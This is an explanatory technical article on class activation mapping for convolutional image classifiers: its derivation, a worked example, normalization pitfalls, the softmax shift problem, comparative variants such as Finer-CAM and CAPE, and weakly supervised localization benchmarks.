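# Class Activation Mapping as an Explanation Method: Advantages and Disadvantages

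## What is class activation mapping, and how is a map computed?

Class activation mapping (CAM) is a technique that shows which regions of an image raised an image classifier's score for a chosen class. For a photograph and the class "dog", CAM produces a coarse grid of numbers, positive where the picture raised the dog score and negative where it lowered that score. Software then stretches the grid over the photograph as a coloured heatmap. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM both to find objects with a network trained only on whole-image labels and to identify which parts of an image such a network relies on to tell classes apart.

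The name now covers a large family of methods. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that create, refine or analyse maps of this kind, some for networks that have little in common with those of 2015. Most of these methods compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activation grids, and they differ mainly in where the weights come from. Grad-CAM, a widely used successor, derives them from gradients. The original CAM takes them directly from the network's last layer, which makes the arithmetic exact but limits the method to one kind of network.

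### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one number per class. CAM explains classifiers that are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes one output at each position. Each output depends only on nearby pixels, and because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces one channel. The grid of activations that a channel produces for an image is called a feature map.

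Later layers take the feature maps of earlier ones as input, so their channels respond to more complicated patterns. In the last layer of one network, Zhou and colleagues found channels that responded to dog faces and others that responded to body fur, and both kinds mattered for the class "Lakeland terrier". The grid also shrinks, because pooling layers merge neighbouring positions. GoogLeNet, one of the networks in their experiments, ends with feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. The grid keeps its layout as it shrinks, so the top left cell of a feature map still corresponds to the top left of the picture.

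An observer can no longer use that layout after a fully connected layer, which links every input to every output with a separate weight. VGG-11, a classifier of the older type, has 25,088 activations at the end of its convolutional part (512 channels times 49 cells) and feeds them into a fully connected layer with 4,096 outputs. That layer's weights take up almost 400 megabytes, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Each output mixes every channel at every cell, and the next layer mixes those outputs again, so none of the resulting numbers corresponds to a particular place in the image.

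A thought experiment in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter from a newer version of the same book, illustrates this. If you scramble the pixels of every training image in the same fixed way and retrain a network made only of fully connected layers, its accuracy is exactly the same, although the images now look like static to a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the ability to localize objects "is lost" in fully connected layers. "Obscured" may be more accurate, since information about position can survive in these layers, though nobody can read it off the weights.

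The last layer of the network produces the class scores, also called logits, which can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. CAM works on the scores before softmax is applied.

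### Where the method came from

CAM relies on global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map with the average of its values. Lin, Chen and Yan introduced GAP in Network in Network (2013) to replace the large fully connected layers at the end of a classifier, not to locate anything. Those layers are prone to overfitting, meaning that they fit the training images too closely and do worse on new ones. Averaging has no weights to train, so it cannot overfit, and Network in Network presented it as a regularizer, a means of reducing overfitting. The paper's network sent the averages directly to softmax, which tied each of the last feature maps to one class.

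A second line of work did aim to locate objects. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is object localization for free?*, trained a network on cluttered scenes using only lists of the objects in each picture. They recast the fully connected layers as convolutions, so that the network produced a grid of scores for every class, one for each window of the image. They then kept only the highest score in each grid, a step called global max pooling. For each class, training therefore adjusted the network using only the highest-scoring window. For example, it raised the highest motorbike score in pictures that contained a motorbike and lowered it in pictures that didn't.

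The network learned roughly where objects were. On Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, its location predictions reached an average precision of 74.5 percent, against 74.8 for R-CNN, a detector trained with bounding boxes. The test required only that the predicted point fall on or very near the object. The network was worse at outlining objects, because it tended to respond to a distinctive part, such as the propeller of an aeroplane.

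Zhou and colleagues combined the two lines of work. They took well-known classifiers and replaced the fully connected layers near the end with global average pooling followed by a single fully connected layer. They said they had not invented the pooling and claimed only the observation that it could be used for accurate localization. They preferred the average to the maximum because one strong response is enough to produce a high maximum, whereas weak responses anywhere on an object lower the average. Training with the average should therefore push the network to respond to the whole object, which they later checked on the ImageNet photographs.

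### The derivation

CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling followed directly by a linear head, a single fully connected layer that turns the pooled values into class scores. We can call this design a GAP-linear network.

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at grid cell $(x,y)$ in the last feature maps, and let $N$ be the number of cells. Pooling gives one average per channel:

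$$F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

The linear head has one weight $w_k^c$ for each pair of channel and class. A positive weight means that activity in the channel counts in favour of the class, and a negative weight means that it counts against. The score is the weighted sum of the averages plus a constant $b_c$, the bias:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c$$

Now substitute the first formula into the second. The weight $w_k^c$ is the same for every cell and both sums are finite, so the order of summation makes no difference:

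$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big) + b_c$$

The expression in the large brackets has one value per grid cell. It is the class activation map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The class score is therefore exactly the average of the map plus the bias. Each cell contributes $M_c(x,y)/N$ to the score, and the bias makes up the rest. The bias is the same for every image and has no location, so a heatmap can't show it. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero after finding that it had little or no effect on classification performance.

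The linear head can also be applied to each cell separately, before any pooling. On a 7 by 7 grid, this gives 49 local scores for "dog", and their average is the dog score of the whole image (up to the bias). A GAP-linear network is therefore equivalent to averaging the outputs of 49 small classifiers with shared weights. CAM displays the local scores before they are averaged.

The original paper defines $F_k$ as a plain sum, without the $1/N$, so the map adds up to the score instead of averaging to it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) restates the method with true averages and points out that rescaling the map for display removes such a constant factor.

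The identity holds only when the head is linear. If the head had two fully connected layers with a nonlinear step between them, each channel would no longer have one fixed weight to apply across the grid. The identity also applies only to the score of one class, while the probability a user sees depends on the scores of all classes.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first responds strongly in the top left cell only, and the second responds weakly in both bottom cells. The head's weights for "cat" are 2 and 0.5, its weights for "dog" are −1 and 3, and its biases are zero.

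| Grid cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Cat map | Dog map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |

The network computes its scores using only the averages of the two channels, which are both 1. The cat score is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the dog score is −1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 2. The averages don't show where in the picture either channel was active, so neither score would change if the strong response were in the top right cell instead.

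CAM applies the same weights to each cell of the grids. For "cat", the top left cell gets 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 8 and each bottom cell gets 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The four values add up to 10, and dividing by four gives the score of 2.5. For "dog", the top left cell gets −4, because the first channel has a negative weight for that class, and each bottom cell gets 6. These values add up to 8, which gives the score of 2.

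Softmax turns the two scores into about 62 percent for "cat" and 38 percent for "dog". Subtracting the dog map from the cat map shows what produced this preference. The result is 12 in the top left, 0 in the top right and −5 in both bottom cells. These values average 0.5, which is exactly the gap between the scores. The cat map alone would not have shown that the bottom of the picture pushed the prediction towards "dog", because its values there are mildly positive.

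### From grid to heatmap

Raw maps are awkward to display, since their values can have any range. The usual remedy is to normalize them, and there is more than one way to do it. According to Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, the original CAM divided every value by the largest one, while later work most often used min-max scaling, which first subtracts the smallest value:

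$$M' = \frac{M}{\max(M)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad M' = \frac{M-\min(M)}{\max(M)-\min(M)}$$

The two formulas give the same result for the cat map above because its minimum is zero, but different results for the dog map. Dividing the dog map by its maximum gives −0.67, 0, 1 and 1, and a display that starts at zero leaves the whole top row dark. Min-max scaling gives 0, 0.4, 1 and 1. The top right cell contributed nothing to the dog score, but min-max scaling shows it at 40 percent of full brightness only because another cell was negative.

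Kim and colleagues found that the same thing happens in real maps, whose minimum is usually below zero. In some images, an exceptionally low value at one spot raised all the other values so much that nearly the entire picture counted as the object. The average effect on accuracy was modest. When they used CAM to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, mean accuracy over three networks was 62.4 percent with min-max scaling and 63.5 percent with division by the maximum.

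Both formulas also remove information about how strong the evidence is. After scaling, the brightest cell always has the value 1, whether it started at 8 or at 0.4. Suppose the example had a third class, "car", with weights 0.1 and −1. Its score would be −0.9 and its map would hold 0.4, 0, −2 and −2. The network scores "car" far below the other two classes, but either formula would still show the top left cell at full brightness, so a viewer could not tell from the heatmap alone that the score was low.

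Even the direction of the scale is a convention. By default, MONAI, a medical imaging software library, maps the smallest value to 1 and the largest to 0, so a reader who expects high numbers to mark important regions would read the map backwards.

The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the input image. For a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software such as MONAI interpolates the values between the centres of the cells, which produces the heatmap's soft blobs but adds no information to the original 49 values. Laying the map over the photograph assumes that each cell represents the patch of image directly beneath it, which is only roughly true because a cell's receptive field can extend well beyond that patch.

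### Discrimination, localization and faithfulness

People ask at least three different things of such a map, and a map can do well on one while failing another.

Class discrimination is how well the maps for different classes in one image highlight different regions, each belonging to its own class. In the worked example, the cat map peaks in the top left and the dog map along the bottom. Zhou and colleagues showed this in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" was brightest on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part.

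Localization is how well the map matches the locations of the objects in the picture. To judge it, someone has to mark where the objects are, usually with boxes or outlines, and measure how much the map overlaps the marked areas. This measurement doesn't take into account how the network works internally.

A map is faithful to the extent that it highlights what the network used, whether or not that is the object. Draelos and Carin set a strict standard in which a method may highlight only locations the network used for its prediction. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the network's score falls.

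The difference between the last two matters most in practice, because classifiers do not always rely on the object. Draelos and Carin mention a model that recognized horses from copyright watermarks. A faithful map for "horse" would highlight the watermark, which would be useless for finding the horse but very valuable as a warning about the model. Eshghi and colleagues note that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people do not want, and that a sharp-looking map can be unfaithful.

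A heatmap can also localize objects well without explaining the network's output. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and when Oquab and colleagues replaced their network's location predictions with the centre of the image, the average precision on Pascal VOC was still 50.9 percent. A heatmap that always highlighted the centre would therefore localize fairly well, but it would carry no information about what the network did. It would also be identical for every class, so it could not discriminate between them.

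The derivation of CAM shows that each value on the grid is the exact contribution of that cell to the score, provided that scaling has not distorted the values. This answers only part of the question of faithfulness, because it does not show which pixels shaped the activations in a bright cell. It also does not guarantee anything about localization. If a network recognizes a briard, a breed of sheepdog, by its head, an accurate map will mark the head and leave out the rest of the dog.

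### The usual case for and against

In favour of CAM, its users commonly list these advantages:

- The maps are specific to a class, so one image can yield a separate map for each label.
- It locates objects without positional supervision, that is, without any training labels that mark where the objects are.
- The map comes out of a single forward pass, the ordinary computation of the scores, with no backward pass to obtain gradients.
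- It is simple, and the map accounts for the class score exactly.

Against it they usually list the following:

- It works directly only on GAP-linear networks. Its users must alter and retrain any other network first.
- The altered network may classify less accurately than the original.
- The map is only as fine as the last feature maps, often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells.
- It tends to mark the most distinctive part of an object and to miss the rest.
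- A bright region may mislead a viewer about which pixels the network used.

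## How well does a map distinguish one class from another?

A GAP-linear network computes its feature maps once per image, and every class uses the same ones. Only the weights in the linear head differ. The cat and dog maps in the worked example came from the same two channels, so subtracting one map from the other leaves only the differences between the weights:

$$M_c(x,y) - M_d(x,y) = \sum_k \left(w_k^c - w_k^d\right) f_k(x,y)$$

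CAM can therefore separate two objects only if the channels of the last convolutional layer respond differently to them. If every channel responded equally to all furry animals, a cat and a dog in the same photograph would be equally bright in the cat map and equally bright in the dog map, whatever the weights.

Ordinary classifiers usually have channels that respond differently to different classes, but some explanation methods other than CAM fail to show this difference. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied Guided Backpropagation, which uses modified gradients to trace a class score back to individual pixels, to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The resulting images for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical. The paper describes CAM and its own method, Grad-CAM, as highly class-discriminative by comparison.

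They also tested Grad-CAM, though not CAM itself, with 43 online workers. The workers looked at visualizations of photographs containing exactly two kinds of object and said which of the two each visualization depicted. They answered correctly 44.44 percent of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which is no better than guessing, and 61.23 percent of the time when the researchers multiplied the same visualizations by a Grad-CAM heatmap. The heatmap clearly added information about the class, though workers still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

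The direct evidence for CAM in the original paper is weaker. The dome and palace maps come from a single photograph, for which Zhou and colleagues printed the maps of the five highest-scoring classes. This example illustrates that maps can differ between classes, but one photograph can't show how often they do. The paper's ImageNet results measure how well boxes fit objects, and a method can fit boxes well without telling classes apart.

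### The same probabilities with different maps

Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, and this creates the main theoretical weakness of CAM. Take any vector $u$ with one entry per channel, and add it to the weights of every class. Every score then changes by the same amount, $\sum_k u_k F_k$, so all the probabilities stay the same for every possible image. The maps do not:

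$$M'_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + \sum_k u_k f_k(x,y)$$

Every class gets the same added pattern, and nothing in the network's predictions limits how strong it is.

In the worked example, let $u = (0, 2)$, which raises the weight of the second channel by 2 for both classes. The table also includes a negative shift, $u = (-3, 0)$. Each map lists the top row of the grid first.

| Vector added | Cat map | Dog map | Cat and dog scores | Cat map minus dog map |
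|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [8, 0; 1, 1] | [−4, 0; 6, 6] | 2.5 and 2 | [12, 0; −5, −5] |
| (0, 2) | [8, 0; 5, 5] | [−4, 0; 10, 10] | 4.5 and 4 | [12, 0; −5, −5] |
| (−3, 0) | [−4, 0; 1, 1] | [−16, 0; 6, 6] | −0.5 and −1 | [12, 0; −5, −5] |

The gap between the scores is 0.5 in every row, so the network always gives "cat" a probability of about 62 percent. But the first shift raises the bottom cells of the cat map from 12.5 percent of the maximum to 62.5 percent. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around regions above 20 percent of the maximum, so their box for "cat" would grow from one cell to the whole picture. The second shift is worse because it makes the top left cell, which held nearly all the evidence for "cat", negative. A heatmap that shows only positive values would then place the cat along the bottom, where the evidence favours "dog".

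This is consistent with the identity behind CAM, because the cat map in each row still averages exactly to the cat score. But the score contains an arbitrary part, so the map, which is an exact breakdown of the score, contains it too. Subtracting one map from another removes this part because $u$ cancels.

The problem isn't unique to CAM. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) pointed out that adding the same function to all class scores can change their pixel gradients arbitrarily without affecting the loss. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with two linear heads that give identical predictions. They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network one layer at a time. On a mosaic of pictures from different classes, 65.7 percent of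 the positive evidence for a class fell in the correct tile with one head, and 11.9 percent with the other.

Heads deliberately built to differ show only that the problem can occur. There is some reason to think that ordinary training keeps it small. For each training image, the softmax loss moves the weights of the correct class one way and those of the other classes the opposite way, and these changes sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weights, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. A large $u$ is therefore unlikely to appear by accident. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so the changes no longer cancel exactly.

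Even then, the zero level of a map is a convention. If the class weights add up to zero, the maps of all the classes average to zero at every cell. A positive value then means that the cell contributes more to this class's score than to the average class's score, and that average depends on which classes the network has.

### Training a head without softmax

One response is to train the head with a loss that does fix the level of each score. A sigmoid function turns a class score into a probability without reference to the other classes:

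$$\sigma(S_c) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-S_c)}$$

A sigmoid turns the cat score of 2.5 into a probability of 92 percent and the shifted score of 4.5 into 99 percent. The shift therefore changes a sigmoid loss, although it has no effect on the softmax output.

Gairola and colleagues found that this choice can matter a great deal. They froze a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and trained only new linear heads on top. Again using layer-wise relevance propagation, they found that the share of positive evidence in the correct tile was 52 percent with a softmax head and 92 percent with a sigmoid head. They suspected that the shift was responsible. However, Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to interpret. CAM may be similarly limited, because it uses the same channel weights as Grad-CAM on a GAP-linear network, up to a constant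 factor.

*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, November 2025) applies the sigmoid remedy directly to CAM and describes two distortions. An "additive logit shift" makes some channels too prominent, as in the second row of the table above, while "sign collapse" makes a channel that supports a class appear to count against it, as in the third row. Mathematically, these are the same shift with opposite signs.

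Their remedy adds a second branch to the network, with the same design as the classification head but with new weights and a sigmoid output for each class. They freeze the original head and all the layers before it, so classification accuracy cannot change. Each training image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others (999 of them on ImageNet), so they give the positive examples extra weight in the loss. At test time, the softmax head picks the class and the sigmoid head supplies the weights for that class's map, with any negative weights set to zero.

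The results are mixed. Top-1 localization counts an image as correct if the network names the right class and the box drawn from the map overlaps the true box well enough. For CAM on ImageNet, it barely moved on VGG-16, and it rose by a little under two points on ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. Grad-CAM gained 7.64 points on VGG-16 but lost 0.80 on ResNet-50 and 0.85 on InceptionV3. For two of the networks, the paper also gives CAM results without the step that removes negative weights:

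| Network | Softmax head | Sigmoid head, all weights | Sigmoid head, negative weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 43.13% | 40.12% | 43.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.69% | 39.82% | 49.44% |

Sigmoid training alone made CAM worse at localization, by almost eight points on ResNet-50. The gain appeared only after Oh and Noh removed the negative weights. The comparison doesn't include a softmax head with its negative weights removed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, depends on the sigmoid.

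A test of faithfulness gave larger but less consistent changes. Oh and Noh multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens everything outside the heatmap's bright regions, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A small fall suggests that the map kept what the network needed. With CAM on ResNet-50, the average fall shrank from 44.17 to 13.86 percent on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs, and from 48.86 to 3.77 percent on Stanford Cars. On VGG-16, the fall also shrank for birds, but it grew for cars, from 31.45 to 43.58 percent. That increase seems to contradict the paper's description of the improvement as "without exception or trade-offs".

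The extra head added 4.8 percent to training time on InceptionV3, 18.1 percent on VGG-16 and 21.5 percent on ResNet-50, where the total rose from 58.2 to 70.7 hours. Producing a prediction and its map took 14 to 19 percent longer. These increases are tolerable. A more basic objection is that the map explains a classifier that did not make the decision. The softmax head makes the prediction, but the map comes from the extra head, which has different weights and a different loss. Once the negative weights are removed, the map also no longer averages to the score of either head.

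It is also unclear whether sigmoid training separates classes better. *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) starts with a sigmoid-trained network, uses each class's map to mask the feature maps, and then trains a softmax classifier on the masked features to make the classes exclusive. Sigmoid training determines the level of each map, but it treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas softmax makes the classes compete. If the only question is why a network preferred "cat" to "dog", subtracting one original map from the other removes the shift without any new training.

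### Closely related classes

Maps for different classes overlap most when the classes are similar, even if the weights contain no unwanted shift. Almost any part of a dog is stronger evidence for every dog breed than for an average class, such as teapot or lorry. The map for each breed can therefore highlight the whole animal, although most of it doesn't help distinguish one breed from another.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, traced the overlap to the weights of the linear classifier. They found that most pairs of classes had dissimilar weights, but each class had a few neighbours with very similar ones. Two classes with almost the same weight for every channel must have almost the same map. Their main example is a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, a bird that resembles the Grandala except for details such as the colour of its wings. The maps for the two species were nearly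 identical and concentrated on the blue body, which raises both scores.

Finer-CAM changes what the map explains. It replaces the score of the target class $c$ with the difference between that score and the score of a similar class $d$. On a GAP-linear network, this amounts to using new channel weights:

$$w_k^{c,d} = w_k^c - \gamma\, w_k^d$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At zero, the result is the ordinary map, and higher values suppress more of what the two classes share. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6, average the results over the three most similar classes, and then set negative values to zero. The method uses the classifier's weights for the Grandala class, so it doesn't need a photograph of one. In the grosbeak example, the method moved the highlight to the wings.

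With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reference class, the softmax shift cancels and the result before the last step equals the difference map from the worked example. At the default setting, 40 percent of the shift remains. The order of the steps also matters. If software sets negative values to zero before subtracting, the cat and dog maps become [8, 0; 1, 1] and [0, 0; 6, 6]. Their difference in the top left cell is 8 instead of 12, because this removes the evidence against "dog". Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished heatmaps in this way gave noisy results.

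The tests of Finer-CAM mainly used a frozen CLIP image encoder, a vision transformer trained on pairs of images and captions, with a new linear classifier on top. One measure was the deletion test, which removes the pixels that are brightest on the map first and records the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A lower area is better. Finer-CAM scored almost the same as Grad-CAM. The area was 0.079 with Grad-CAM and 0.076 with Finer-CAM on Birds-525, a set of 525 bird species, and 0.024 with both methods on CUB-200-2011 and Stanford Cars. On a set of fish photographs, it rose from 0.037 with Grad-CAM to 0.039 with Finer-CAM.

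Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because it follows only the target class. If the deleted pixels supported both the grosbeak and the Grandala, the grosbeak's confidence would fall whether or not those pixels distinguished the two birds. They therefore measured how much further the confidence of the target class fell than that of its closest rival:

$$RD = (p_c - p_c^*) - (p_d - p_d^*)$$

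The starred values are the probabilities after masking. With the brightest 5 percent of pixels masked, this relative drop rose from 0.174 to 0.192 on Birds-525 and from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB-200-2011.

The argument is reasonable, but the relative drop favours Finer-CAM because it measures how well a map finds the regions that separate a class from its rival, which is what Finer-CAM is designed to do. When Zhang and colleagues compared the target only with the second-ranked class, the relative drop was 0.198, and they acknowledged that this comparison optimized the measure directly. Comparing the target with the fourth-ranked class gave 0.174, the same as plain Grad-CAM. The evidence supports a modest improvement in finding what distinguishes two particular classes, but it doesn't show that the maps are more faithful in general.

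The map also depends on the choice of reference class. For one yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, while comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back. All of these can be correct, since different features separate the bird from different species. The method is of little use when no other class resembles the target, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often failed when the classifier's prediction was wrong.

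Comparing similar classes can also hide shortcuts they have in common. In one photograph, Grad-CAM partly highlighted the beach behind a bird, and Finer-CAM suppressed the beach because the similar classes shared that background. Finer-CAM's map looks cleaner, but an ordinary map is better for checking whether the classifier relies on beaches to recognize shorebirds.

The idea of explaining differences between scores dates back to at least 2019. That year, *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy* (Qin, Kim and Gedeon) introduced infoCAM, a map of the difference between the evidence for the true label and for the other labels, and reported better localization than CAM. The idea has since become more common, and Eshghi and colleagues count comparative explanations among the main directions of the field in 2026.

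### Why the brightness of two maps is not comparable

Comparing the colours of two heatmaps is meaningless because software normalizes each map separately. In the worked example, a value of 8 for "cat" and 6 for "dog" end up with the same colour. The scaling can hide even an extremely low score. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99 percent. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, although the probabilities of both classes were practically zero. They presented this as robustness to manipulation, which it is, but a viewer could not have learned from those maps that the network had rejected both classes.

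Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, give the example of a Siberian Husky and an Alaskan Malamute, two similar breeds whose normalized maps had similar values in the same places. Subtracting one map from the other gave no meaningful comparison. They note that dividing all the maps by one common maximum would make them comparable. In the worked example, the brightest cell would then be 1 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dog", while the brightest cell for "car" would fall from 1 to 0.05. The softmax shift still affects these ratios, so comparing two maps by their raw difference is safer.

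Even on a common scale, the maps don't show how much each cell contributed to a probability. Applying softmax at every cell and averaging the results gives a different prediction from the network's. In the worked example, the four cells would give "cat" probabilities of about 100, 50, 1 and 1 percent. Their average is 38 percent, while the network gives 62 percent, so the predicted class would change from "cat" to "dog".

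Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the classifier. Their method, CAPE, applies softmax at each cell, weights the results by the cell's overall activity, and sums them to produce the prediction. The values in its map for "Husky" therefore add up to the probability of "Husky", and a user can compare them directly with the values for "Malamute". The new output layer needs training, usually to imitate the original classifier, and its predictions don't always match the original ones.

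CAPE's maps also mainly highlight what separates similar classes and leave out much of what those classes share, such as a dog's torso. They therefore score lower on common tests that keep only the highlighted region and check whether the network still recognizes the object. Chowdhury and colleagues offer a second version that restores the shared regions and scores better on those tests, but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

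## How well does it locate objects without being trained on locations?

A heatmap fades out, so it has no clear edge to compare directly with the outline of an object. To turn each map into a box, Zhou and colleagues kept the parts above 20 percent of the map's maximum, took the largest connected region, and drew the smallest upright rectangle around it.

Suppose a map has values of 10 on a dog's head, 3 on its body and 1.5 on its tail. The cut-off is 20% of the highest value, which is 2 here, so the box covers the head and body but misses the tail. If the value on the head were 20, the cut-off would rise to 4 and the box would shrink to the head, even though the evidence from the body is unchanged. The procedure also gives only one box per class. If two dogs stand apart, only the larger region gets a box, and if they touch, they may share one.

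The usual measure of a box is its intersection over union (IoU) with a box that a person has drawn around the object. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Most tests accept an IoU of 0.5, which is lenient. A box passes if it lies inside the true box and covers half of it, or if it encloses the true box and has twice its area. *Pro2SAM* (2025) lists CAM's accuracy on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs as 73.3 percent at an IoU of 0.5 but only 19.9 percent at 0.7. On ImageNet, it falls from 65.7 to 41.6 percent.

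### The results of 2015

ImageNet's localization test allows five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box. An image counts as correct if at least one guess has the right class and a box with an IoU of 0.5 or more. The top-1 version allows a single guess. Zhou and colleagues reported these error rates on the validation images:

| Network and method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
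| GoogLeNet-GAP, CAM | 56.40% | 43.00% |
| VGGnet-GAP, CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| GoogLeNet with global max pooling | 57.78% | 45.26% |
| Original GoogLeNet, CAM | 60.09% | 49.34% |
| Original GoogLeNet, backpropagation to the pixels | 61.31% | 50.55% |

The 43 percent error rate includes the 13.2 percent of images for which GoogLeNet-GAP's five guesses left out the right class. When the guesses included the right class, the box was good enough in about two thirds of cases. The original GoogLeNet classified images more accurately but located objects less accurately, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to its coarser grid (7 by 7 cells instead of 14 by 14).

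The comparison of average and max pooling modestly supports the argument that averaging makes a network respond to more of the object. Top-5 localization error was 2.26 points lower with average pooling. But the network with max pooling was also 0.7 points worse at classification, so differences in the boxes may not explain the whole gap.

On the separate test set, GoogLeNet-GAP had a top-5 error of 42.9 percent, which fell to 37.1 percent with a different rule for choosing boxes. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7 percent, so training without them raised the error by at least 10 points. Zhou and colleagues called the 37.1 percent surprisingly close to the 34.2 percent of AlexNet, which was also trained with boxes, but AlexNet was an older and weaker network.

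The rule behind the 37.1 percent divided the five guesses differently, using a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues adopted it because it improved results on the validation images, which they could measure only because those images were annotated with boxes.

"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" also tested CAM on photographs of 200 bird species. The maps used the weights of a linear classifier trained to recognize the species from GoogLeNet-GAP's pooled features. Boxes drawn from these maps reached an IoU of 0.5 in 41.0 percent of images, against 5.5 percent by chance. Cropping every photograph to its CAM box and retraining the classifier raised its accuracy from 63.0 to 67.8 percent, compared with 70.5 percent using boxes drawn by people.

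### Hidden location labels

CAM is trained without object locations, but the quality of its boxes also depends on settings that the training labels can't determine, such as the cut-off, the learning rate and the size of the grid. Choosing between a 20 percent and a 30 percent cut-off, for example, requires comparing the boxes with the actual locations of objects.

The best cut-off varies widely between networks and images. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, applied CAM to three families of recent convolutional networks and found average optimal cut-offs of 45, 28.5 and 4.1 percent. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) applied a related method to radar images and found that no fixed cut-off suited them all. On one image, 45 percent worked well, while 30 percent included too much background.

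Localization also depends on when training stops, because a network doesn't become good at classifying and localizing at the same point in training. *PixelCAM* (2025) describes a method for microscope images of tissue that learns from an existing network's maps. On one dataset, the method scored 51.2 with a version of that network chosen using location labels and 35.6 with a version chosen by classification accuracy. With another source of maps, it scored about a point higher with the version chosen by classification accuracy.

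Between 2016 and 2019, the best published top-1 localization accuracy rose from 49.4 to 62.3 percent on bird images and from 43.6 to 48.7 percent on ImageNet. Choe, Oh and colleagues called these improvements "illusory" in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). They pointed out that some researchers had chosen settings using results on the test images, and others had set the heatmap cut-off after inspecting a few pictures. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), says more mildly that the gains may have been overestimated.

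### CAM and its successors with equal supervision

Choe and colleagues divided each dataset into a large training set with class labels only, a small set with location labels for choosing settings, and a test set. The small set had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for birds, and 25 for OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs with 100 classes. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on each of three networks. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

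They always used the map of the true class, so classification errors didn't count. For ImageNet, they measured the share of images with a good enough box at the best possible cut-off $\tau$:

$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2}(\delta) = \max_{\tau} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{boxes}_n(\tau), B_n) \geq \delta\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $B_n$ is the true box. If a map produces several boxes, the best match counts. The final score is the average for $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The other two datasets include object outlines, so Choe and colleagues could score pixels instead of boxes, using average precision over all cut-offs. These measures make the comparison fairer, but the box score overstates the accuracy that someone who has to fix the cut-off in advance would get.

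The same change can also improve one measure and worsen another. When Oh and Noh added their sigmoid branch to Grad-CAM on InceptionV3, accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 fell by 1.17 points, while MaxBoxAccV2 rose by 0.76.

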